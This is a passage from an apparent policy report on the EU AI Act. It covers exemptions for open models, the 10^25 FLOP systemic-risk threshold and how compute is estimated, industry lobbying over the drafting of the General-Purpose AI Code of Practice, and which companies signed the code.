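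Hacker suggested a limit of about 10^23 computing operations, or performance equal to GPT-3.5. The Commission now treats 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and associates that figure with small models of about one billion parameters. A ban starting at 10^23 operations would have covered nearly every open model that the Act regulates, including many weaker than GPT-3.5.

LAION argued that openness makes models safer. Its second letter, *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), compared open models to the Linux operating system, whose flaws people around the world can find and fix quickly. The argument is persuasive for flaws that hurt users, who have good reason to install the fix, but weaker for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who wants a model's help with malware will keep the old copy.

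The July 2023 paper gives an example of outside scrutiny. A reporter investigated why Lensa, an app that turns photos into illustrations, produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, and because LAION had published the training dataset, the reporter could find specific images that encouraged this behaviour. The reporter needed the dataset itself, but a developer can qualify for the exemption by publishing the weights and only a summary of the data.

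Hacker agreed with LAION that open models help competition and limit market concentration. But developers cannot withdraw a model once they have published its weights. This matters most when the model is very capable, which is a good reason not to exempt models that pose systemic risk. The Act allows a provider to publish the weights of such a model but requires it to reduce the risks, and it has few ways to do so once people have downloaded the model.

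### Requests in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, developers of open models were asking the EU to promote their work as well as exempt it. In November, before a summit on Europe's digital independence, a group of companies and non-profits urged governments to make open source central to their plans in Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025). The signatories include Mistral, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION and the image-model company Black Forest Labs, but not Meta.

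Meta had refused that July to sign the Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" (ITPro, *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*). In August 2026 the company released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models that can run on a laptop, and Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favour of American open-source AI. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zuckerberg's argument that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. LAION had made a similar argument to Parliament in 2023, but it wanted Europe to stop depending on foreign companies.

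The 2026 amendments to the Act left Article 53 unchanged. If Muse Glimmer counts as general-purpose AI, Meta can claim the exemption only if the model's licence omits Llama's limits on successful products and competing models.

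## The computing threshold for models with systemic risk

An open licence does not exempt a model that poses systemic risk, a classification that depends largely on how much computing was used to train the model. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition, presumes that a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps by a computer. Each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much computing, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP took a hundred times as much as one trained with 10^24.

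### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission explains in its July 2025 guidelines that a provider can learn this before training starts, because developers plan large training runs and reserve chips in advance. The provider should estimate the total computing before the main run, report it to two significant figures and explain its method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must track its computing for as long as it develops the model.

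*Article 52*, in the Commission's online edition, lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and meet the extra duties while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards. If it has trained the model to refuse questions about weapons, for example, the Commission treats the risk as one the provider is managing, so the duties still apply.

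The provider's best argument is usually that its model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission says this standard will rise as capabilities increase, so the provider of a model that was at the frontier in 2024 might have a good case in 2026. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a highly capable model must also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk to be classified as posing it. A provider could argue this under the guidelines, but it would be hard to show that one of the world's most capable models is harmless without pointing to safeguards.

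The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Recital 111 lists criteria including the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP. The threshold does not prevent that. It is less clear whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model, since the Commission's guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as modelling physical systems.

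The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule that the Act empowers it to adopt and that Parliament or the Council can block. The Act requires the Commission to do so when necessary for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art".

### How to estimate training compute

A developer can start from its hardware and multiply the number of chips by how long they ran and the speed they actually achieved. Outsiders rarely have those figures, but they can often use a simpler formula:

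training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Models such as Mixtral 8x7B use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the systemic-risk threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

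The formula covers the main training run, but the legal total under Recital 111 includes all computing meant to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The additional computing makes little difference for Llama 3.1 405B, but it could put a model that the formula estimates at 9.5 × 10^24 over the threshold.

### Where the number came from

Parliament wanted the Act itself to define the most powerful models, while the Council wanted to leave that to the Commission. As a compromise, the final Act includes a computing threshold that the Commission can change.

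President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already imposed reporting requirements on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (*Beyond Training*, 2026). The EU set its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of that. In Recital 111, lawmakers explain why they used computing power as a stand-in for capability, but not why they chose that number.

A possible reason lies in the models that existed in December 2023. The research group Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many large models, some from published details and others from test scores.

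| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23, by the formula | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 |
| Inflection-2 (November 2023) | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5 |
| Mistral Large (February 2024) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 |
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 |

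At the time of the deal, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Ultra were above the threshold, and Inflection-2 was right at it. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered none of them. The Commission said in a 2024 question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which "a handful of companies" were then developing.

Mistral probably joined them within three months. Epoch AI's figure for Mistral Large is rough because it was estimated from the training cost. If it is correct, the company that French ministers had tried to protect crossed the threshold before the Act entered into force. Aleph Alpha's warning that a fixed threshold would go out of date came true quickly for European developers.

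### The lower line and the one-third rule

The Act sets no numerical threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, so the Commission supplied one in its 2025 guidelines. Under these, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text, criteria that GPT-3 would meet.

This is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech. An unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

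Orrick's comparison of the two versions shows that the Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after the consultation because the smaller models it had used as examples came from academics and non-profits, and it didn't consider them representative of the models the Act should cover. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the eight reference models in the final version range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

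The Commission associates its 10^23 FLOP threshold with models of one billion parameters. By the formula, a model of that size would reach the threshold only if it were trained on at least about 17 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the company does not know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model posed systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it did not, according to the law firm Freshfields.

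Very few companies will come near this threshold. If the twenty-person firm with the CV-screening tool retrained Llama 3.1 405B on job applications, it would reach the threshold by using a third of the original training computing. Since the number of parameters stays the same, that means a third of the original data, or 5.2 trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per CV, the firm would need more than five billion CVs. Under the fallback figure, it would still need well over a billion.

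The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly "forward-looking". If the original model posed systemic risk, a company whose modification met the test would have to notify the Commission and take on all the Article 55 duties, because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks.

### Raising, replacing or dropping the threshold

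Before the Act passed, Microsoft accepted rules for the most capable models, which implies some cutoff between those models and the rest. Google, Aleph Alpha and the German AI Association objected either to a separate tier or to defining it by computing power.

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells language models to businesses, continued the argument after the law was settled. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), its paper on the subject, contends that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk, because capabilities also depend on data quality, model design and work done after training. That is true, and the Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy".

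The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the best reply, arguing that a threshold can identify the models that deserve evaluation. The evaluation then has to establish how dangerous they are. Compute suits this purpose because providers can calculate it before training, whereas they can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

User numbers, which Spain had wanted to use for one of its tiers, have the same drawback, because a developer learns them only after release, when it is too late to secure the weights against theft during training. Recital 111 says that future thresholds could take user numbers into account. This makes sense for harms that grow with a model's reach, such as a bias that affects millions of people.

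In April and May 2025 the Commission consulted on its draft guidelines. One detailed industry response is in the German parliament's lobby register under the title *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. It names no author, although Meta is an unlikely one, since the paper says that Llama 4's licence does not meet the Act's definition of open source. The paper accepts compute as the most practical measure for now, ahead of the amount of data or money that goes into a model, and makes four main requests about it:

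- The Commission should raise the systemic-risk line to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began in August 2025.
- Providers should be able to choose a test based on capabilities instead.
- Computing used to generate synthetic data should not count, because developers discard much of the data and cannot isolate the share that they keep.
- A company should not become the provider of a systemic-risk model just because its modification takes the combined total past 10^25.

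The first request would have put many models below the threshold. Of those with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26, and the Opus figure is speculative. GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, would have fallen below the threshold. The paper complained that the existing threshold covered "less capable models" than lawmakers had intended. That description fit Inflection-2 by then, but not GPT-4.5.

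Some researchers also favour a higher threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly, and notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

The Commission did not raise the threshold. It let providers use test results to contest the presumption of systemic risk, but they have to meet the duties in the meantime. This concession was much smaller than the optional test the industry paper proposed. The request on synthetic data faced a bigger obstacle, because Recital 111 lists synthetic data among the things that count toward the threshold.

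The companies got more of what they wanted on modifications. The paper had warned that a small firm could push a model just over the 10^25 threshold with a trivial change, and then have to meet all the systemic-risk duties. Under the final one-third rule, a trivial change doesn't make the firm a provider. The paper also warned that developers would skip minor safety improvements to stay under the threshold. That problem remains for the original developer, since any further training it does counts towards its total.

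### Ways for a capable model to stay below the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Epoch AI tested a method for estimating models' training compute from their test scores by applying it to several models whose compute was known. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold, but it scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-v2 scored like a model trained with more than four times its actual compute. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so neither case proves much alone. Still, a model just below the threshold can perform as well as one just above it.

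It is less clear what the Commission should do about this. Recital 111 says it should adjust the threshold for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms make smaller training runs more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper computing lets ordinary developers pass 10^25 with models well behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. Adding capability benchmarks, as the recital also suggests, would help with both problems, but the industry paper concedes that benchmarks are quickly saturated and replaced.

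In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which can give it much of the large model's ability with far less computing. The Commission has mostly stopped providers from avoiding the threshold by distilling their own models. It treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that smaller variants stay within the rules if the larger original met the test. Distilling a competitor's model is harder to address, because the company doing it may not know how much computing the competitor used.

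**Computing after training.** OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use extra computing on each answer to work through a problem at length before they reply. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to do this before release counts towards the threshold. The computing it uses for each answer after release does not, and *Beyond Training* describes the Act as "silent" on it. A model below the threshold could therefore match a larger one on hard problems by working on them for longer. This is the most serious gap in the threshold, because developers now get much of their progress this way. The Commission can designate such a model, but only after somebody has noticed it. In its published answers on the Act, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

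*Beyond Training* summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to build a frontier model under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing when the model answers. The Act's broad definition of training compute covers much of the first three when a developer works with its own models. Enforcement is harder, because regulators rely on figures that companies report themselves. Epoch AI thought 22 models were below 10^25 but couldn't confidently rule out that they were above it, so an outsider would struggle to challenge a developer that claimed 9 × 10^24.

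The companies with the most capable models have little reason to try this. Training Grok-3 took about 46 times the threshold, and no leading developer would give up that much computing to avoid some evaluations and paperwork. The incentive is stronger for a company such as Mistral, which has trained models close to the threshold and has fewer people to do the extra work. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover, so reporting a false figure carries a considerable risk.

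### The threshold in 2026

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, far more than existed in December 2023. The number in 2026 is certainly higher, but nobody outside the companies can give an exact count because many developers don't publish the necessary details. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

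Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would only temporarily reduce the number of models covered. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above that level by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

As of 27 July 2026, the Act still set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The Digital Omnibus did not amend Article 51, and the Commission had not used its power to change the number. The Commission mentions that power in its published answers but does not propose a new figure. Providers can ask the Commission for an exception for each model that exceeds the threshold but is well behind the most advanced models.

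## How companies shaped the Code of Practice while it was being drafted

Companies that failed to raise the computing threshold could still influence what providers above it must do. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, but doesn't specify which risks count or who should do the evaluating. The Code of Practice had to settle both questions, along with how to respect copyright, and model makers commented on every draft.

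### How the drafting worked

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three models with systemic risk. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), the AI Office chose the thirteen for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests in the outcome.

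Companies, academics, civil society groups and rightsholders could apply to take part in the drafting. Most accounts put the number of participants at about 1,000, but *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of Parliament, gives nearly 1,400 for the first round.

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) counts 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the third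 draft was due in the week of 17 February. It came out on 11 March, and comments were due by 30 March.

The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025. The experts missed that deadline, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models took effect.

### Separate workshops for model providers

The chairs also held workshops that only model providers could attend. This had a practical justification, since the providers' staff know best whether a proposed test is feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Office had included civil society without being obliged to and had given providers direct access in return.

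In *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation published on 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl said that companies had a structural advantage in the drafting of the Code. The investigation draws on interviews with participants, some of them anonymous, and on lobbying papers that Google, Microsoft and the employers' federation BusinessEurope had sent to national governments.

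The reported list of workshop invitees included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral was also on the list. The 350 or so other organisations could not attend. Participants told the investigators that the AI Office had promised to share the minutes but did not.

Those other organisations took part through working groups and large plenary meetings. They submitted questions in advance on an online platform and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting. An official of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but didn't get one, so she or he wrote down names from the screen to find possible allies. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest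 of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression group, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants in the drafting process "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but they had much better access to the people writing the Code.

Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to contribute "through the same channels". His second claim is hard to reconcile with the chairs' opening statement to the third draft, which lists the provider workshops as a separate part of the process. The chairs also wrote in that statement that they tried to make their work "as transparent and accessible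 to stakeholders as possible".

The two campaign groups also objected to the contractors the Commission had hired to support the AI Office: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. CEPS has Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. The groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025).

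Insiders said the contractors mostly organised meetings and handled communications, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could have affected the code, though the investigation gives no example of one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

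Complaints about access continued until the end of the drafting. On 30 June, ten days before the Code was published, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage.

The drafts are more useful evidence of companies' influence on the text than the companies' better access, which does not prove that they changed it. The chairs often added notes to the drafts on what they had changed and who had asked for it.

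### Which risks a provider must assess

Providers have to test for and reduce only the risks they have identified, so the list of risks largely determines how much work the rest of the safety chapter creates. According to DLA Piper (2024), the first draft listed cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

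In the second draft, the experts split the list of risks in two. Signatories would "commit to treating" five risks as systemic, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination". They would only have to consider those on the second list, such as invasions of privacy, sexual images of children and major accidents.

Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to be moved to the list of optional risks. The third draft moved it there, under the heading "other types of risk for potential consideration". Under that draft, a provider had to assess discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

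This is unusually good evidence of influence, because the companies made a narrow request in writing and the next draft included the change. But they also had a legal argument that the chairs may have found convincing on its own. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but a small, old model can rank women below men just as easily as a new one.

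Civil society groups answered that the same definition expressly mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, found a "clear intent" in the Act to cover these effects. Eight current and former members of Parliament also wrote to the Commission expressing "great concern".

In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups pointed out that outside evaluators would look only at the risks a provider had selected, and that providers could argue they did not have to tell their customers about the others. That matters to a twenty-person firm with a CV-screening tool, because discrimination is the risk it most needs to know about. Even under the second draft, a provider's description of how it had dealt with biased training data would have gone only to the authorities.

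*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed making "harmful manipulation" optional too. It argued that manipulation depends mostly on the product built around a model, and that the Act already bans manipulative AI systems.

The experts refused, and the final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code also partly restored the emphasis on fundamental rights. Risks to these rights, including discrimination and harm to privacy, are one of five broad types that a provider must consider when it looks for further systemic risks. But the provider still decides whether they are serious enough to count, so Google and Microsoft kept most of what they had won in March.

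### Copyright

An anonymous participant from a non-profit told the investigators that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter because it covers how companies collect the data their models depend on.

EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for data, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Websites often express an opt-out in a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. All the drafts required signatories to use crawlers that obey this file, and companies and rightsholders disagreed mainly about other issues.

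| Issue | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from other companies | "Copyright due diligence" before acquiring them | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" on whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt | No measure |
| Piracy sites | "Reasonable and proportionate measures" to avoid "widely known" ones | "Reasonable efforts" to avoid those that courts or authorities have recognised | Exclude those that courts or authorities have recognised |
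| Paywalls | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access | Do not circumvent them | Do not circumvent them |
| Output that copies training data | "Best efforts" to prevent it in training | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards to prevent it |
| Complaints from rightsholders | About unauthorised use of their works | About breaches of the code | About breaches of the code |

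Google and Microsoft objected most to the first row. They argued that checking datasets and ensuring lawful access would force them to "demonstrate proof of compliance" and would "reverse the burden of proof" in copyright law. Normally, a rightsholder who sues must prove infringement. The second draft did not formally change that rule, but the records it required could have helped rightsholders prove their case.

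The companies won the dispute over checks on purchased datasets. The third draft reduced the check to a question about robots.txt, which a company could answer by reading the seller's website. EANA, which represents European news agencies, complained that AI companies could now rely on sellers' "self-serving declarations". The final code has no measure on purchased datasets, which the law firm William Fry calls a practical blind spot, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. Companies still have to obey copyright law when they buy data, but the code does not require them to find out how the seller got it.

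Open Future noted in *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025) that the Code's third draft dealt mostly with data from web crawling. The draft left out downloads of ready-made collections such as LibGen, a library of 7.5 million pirated books that Meta used to train Llama 3.

Rightsholders did better on piracy sites, though not as well as they had hoped. *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, by the Swedish group Rättighetsalliansen, warned that AI companies could scrape any pirate site that no court or authority had yet recognised as one, and court cases are slow. The final code still covered only recognised sites, but it removed the words "reasonable efforts", so signatories must exclude all of them.

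The third draft was stronger in places than its critics suggested. Its ban on circumventing paywalls was firmer than the "efforts" in the second draft. The copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) also kept the prohibition on infringing uses of a model for all models except open-source ones, although Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that this had become a promise of reasonable efforts. The section did weaken a different measure, on preventing models from memorising their training data, but the final code strengthened it again.

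The European Writers' Council wanted companies to list every copyrighted work they had trained on, so that authors could check whether their opt-outs had been respected, but no draft required this. The second draft would at least have made signatories publish the names of their crawlers and how they treated opt-outs. The third required only "reasonable measures" to let affected rightsholders obtain that information. The economics think tank Bruegel (2025), by contrast, found even the third draft "unnecessarily restrictive", although it agreed that companies should not train models on pirated content.

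### Reports to the AI Office and the public

The safety chapter requires two main documents. A framework sets out how a company manages systemic risks in general, and a model report covers the risks, tests and safeguards for one model. Both go to the AI Office, but companies and civil society groups disagreed about how much of them the public should see.

Providers complained that publishing model reports, as the first draft required, was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The chairs recorded this complaint in the second draft and eased the rule. Signatories would still publish their frameworks and model reports "at a minimum", but could remove sensitive commercial information or publish a shorter document instead, such as the system cards that many companies already release. The draft suggested that signatories publish these documents within five days of a model's release.

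The third draft dropped the minimum and had signatories publish information only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". It also removed the suggested deadline and all the other performance indicators, which were meant to show whether a company was keeping its promises. Under the final code, signatories publish summaries of the two documents, subject to a similar test of necessity. A company that thinks publication would not help to reduce systemic risks could therefore argue for publishing nothing.

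Makers of less powerful models have even less to publish. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group that took part in the drafting, complained in its comments on the third draft that these makers would have to disclose only "contact details" to the public. That was correct for the code's documentation measure, but the Act separately requires a public summary of training content.

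Companies also won changes to what the AI Office receives. The first draft would have required a model report to match the documents a company used for its own decisions. Some respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving any research into systemic risks before it began. The chairs accepted this and removed the requirement. This was sensible, because regulators learn more from a company whose researchers write frankly to each other.

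Providers also worried that sending a report to the AI Office before release would look like asking for permission. The second draft made the report due at the time of release. In the third draft, the chairs dropped a requirement to check, six months after release, whether a company had followed its own framework. Providers in particular had said this check would create a lot of paperwork without making models much safer.

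### Outside evaluation

The companies had less success in opposing compulsory independent testing of their models. After the first draft, some participants asked for stricter requirements, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few qualified evaluators and that compulsory assessment could become a system of pre-release approval.

The second draft required outside assessors when a company could not show that its new model posed no more risk than models already on the market, or when it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. A company that could not find a qualified assessor could do the work internally and explain why.

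The third draft went further in one respect, by requiring companies to get outside assessments of every systemic risk they had identified, unless the model was derived from a safe one or was "similarly safe" to another model that met certain conditions. In return, the chairs gave them until November 2025 to find assessors and let them reject any assessor who would not protect confidential information. Companies would also have to give outside researchers free access to released models and promise not to retaliate against those who followed the rules.

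The industry paper in the German register asked for outside evaluation to be optional. The final code kept it compulsory, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the code, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exemption requires details, such as the other model's architecture, that a company typically has only for its own models. OpenAI will therefore be able to use it for a minor update to one of its own models, but will rarely be able to rely on tests of Google's. The second exemption is a bigger loophole while qualified evaluators are scarce.

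(Corporate Europe Observatory quotes requests from Google, Microsoft and Meta but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. The chairs' notes usually refer only to "providers", so they don't show which of the companies asked for what.)

### Whether a voluntary code can go beyond the law

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft complained that the draft's requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act". The companies argue that Parliament and the Council decided what duties model makers should have, and that thirteen unelected experts have no authority to add to them. They also argue that the code should not require more than the law does, because its purpose is to help companies show that they comply with the law.

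Companies do not have to sign the code, but William Fry's lawyers warn that those that do not may face closer scrutiny, and the AI Office may well come to treat the code as the normal standard. If so, the code could become hard to avoid.

Article 55 does not require outside evaluation of the model. The industry paper cites Recital 114, part of the Act's preamble, which refers to internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. The law's history also supports the companies' argument, because negotiators in 2023 dropped Spain's proposal for compulsory outside testing.

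The chairs read the same recital differently. If external testing is sometimes appropriate, someone has to specify when, and they thought it was appropriate when a model might pose new risks or its maker lacked the necessary expertise. That reasoning is a reasonable defense of the second draft, which required outside evaluators only in those cases. The final code is harder to defend this way because it makes outside evaluation the rule and companies have to qualify for an exemption. The companies are right that the code goes further than the Act's text on external testing. That would be a strong objection to a binding rule, but it is weaker against a code that companies can decline to sign, especially since a company that tests its own model has an interest in the result.

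A code that helps companies prove compliance should not ask for less than the law either. CDT made this point about fundamental rights. A member of the European Parliament later made it about energy, because the Act requires providers to keep information on their models' energy consumption up to date, but the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it. The member complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026). Anjinho asked the Commission to address the energy rules and to explain why it thinks it cannot assess individual parts of the code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act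 implementation*).

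## Who signed the Code of Practice, who refused, and what signing changes

During the drafting, Google, Microsoft and Meta complained that the Code of Practice asked for more than the AI Act does. The final text still asked for more than the Act on outside evaluation. Google and Microsoft signed it anyway, and Meta refused.

The European Commission publishes a list of signatories. In September 2026 the list showed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, had signed only one of the three chapters.

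| Chapters signed | Developers |
|---|---|
| All three | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Bria AI, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| Safety and security only | xAI |
| None | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Stability AI, among others |

The list of signatories got shorter in 2026, but no large developer left it. In April the European Commission named 28 full signatories. By September AI Studio Delta had joined and eight others had left: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. The Commission did not explain the departures. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the code is open to companies that only expect to build a general-purpose model in the future, so some of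 the eight may have had no model for it to cover. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta still had not signed at the end of July 2026, a year after it refused.

(The more than 180 signatories in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

### The reasons companies gave

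Joel Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, announced on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the code, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes his objections that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. Kaplan also warned that the code could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

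Kaplan was right that the code goes beyond the Act, but his complaint about uncertainty is more surprising, because the Commission promotes the code as a way to get more legal certainty. A company that signs knows which document the AI Office will check it against, but it may not know what the document requires. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a European Commission study published in October 2026, fifteen months after the code came out, examines how to interpret just one of its commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The commitment divides the work into four roles (overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance), and according to the study, this division needs the most clarification. That supports Kaplan's complaint, but a company that refuses the code has only the much shorter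 Article 55 to go on, which is even less certain.

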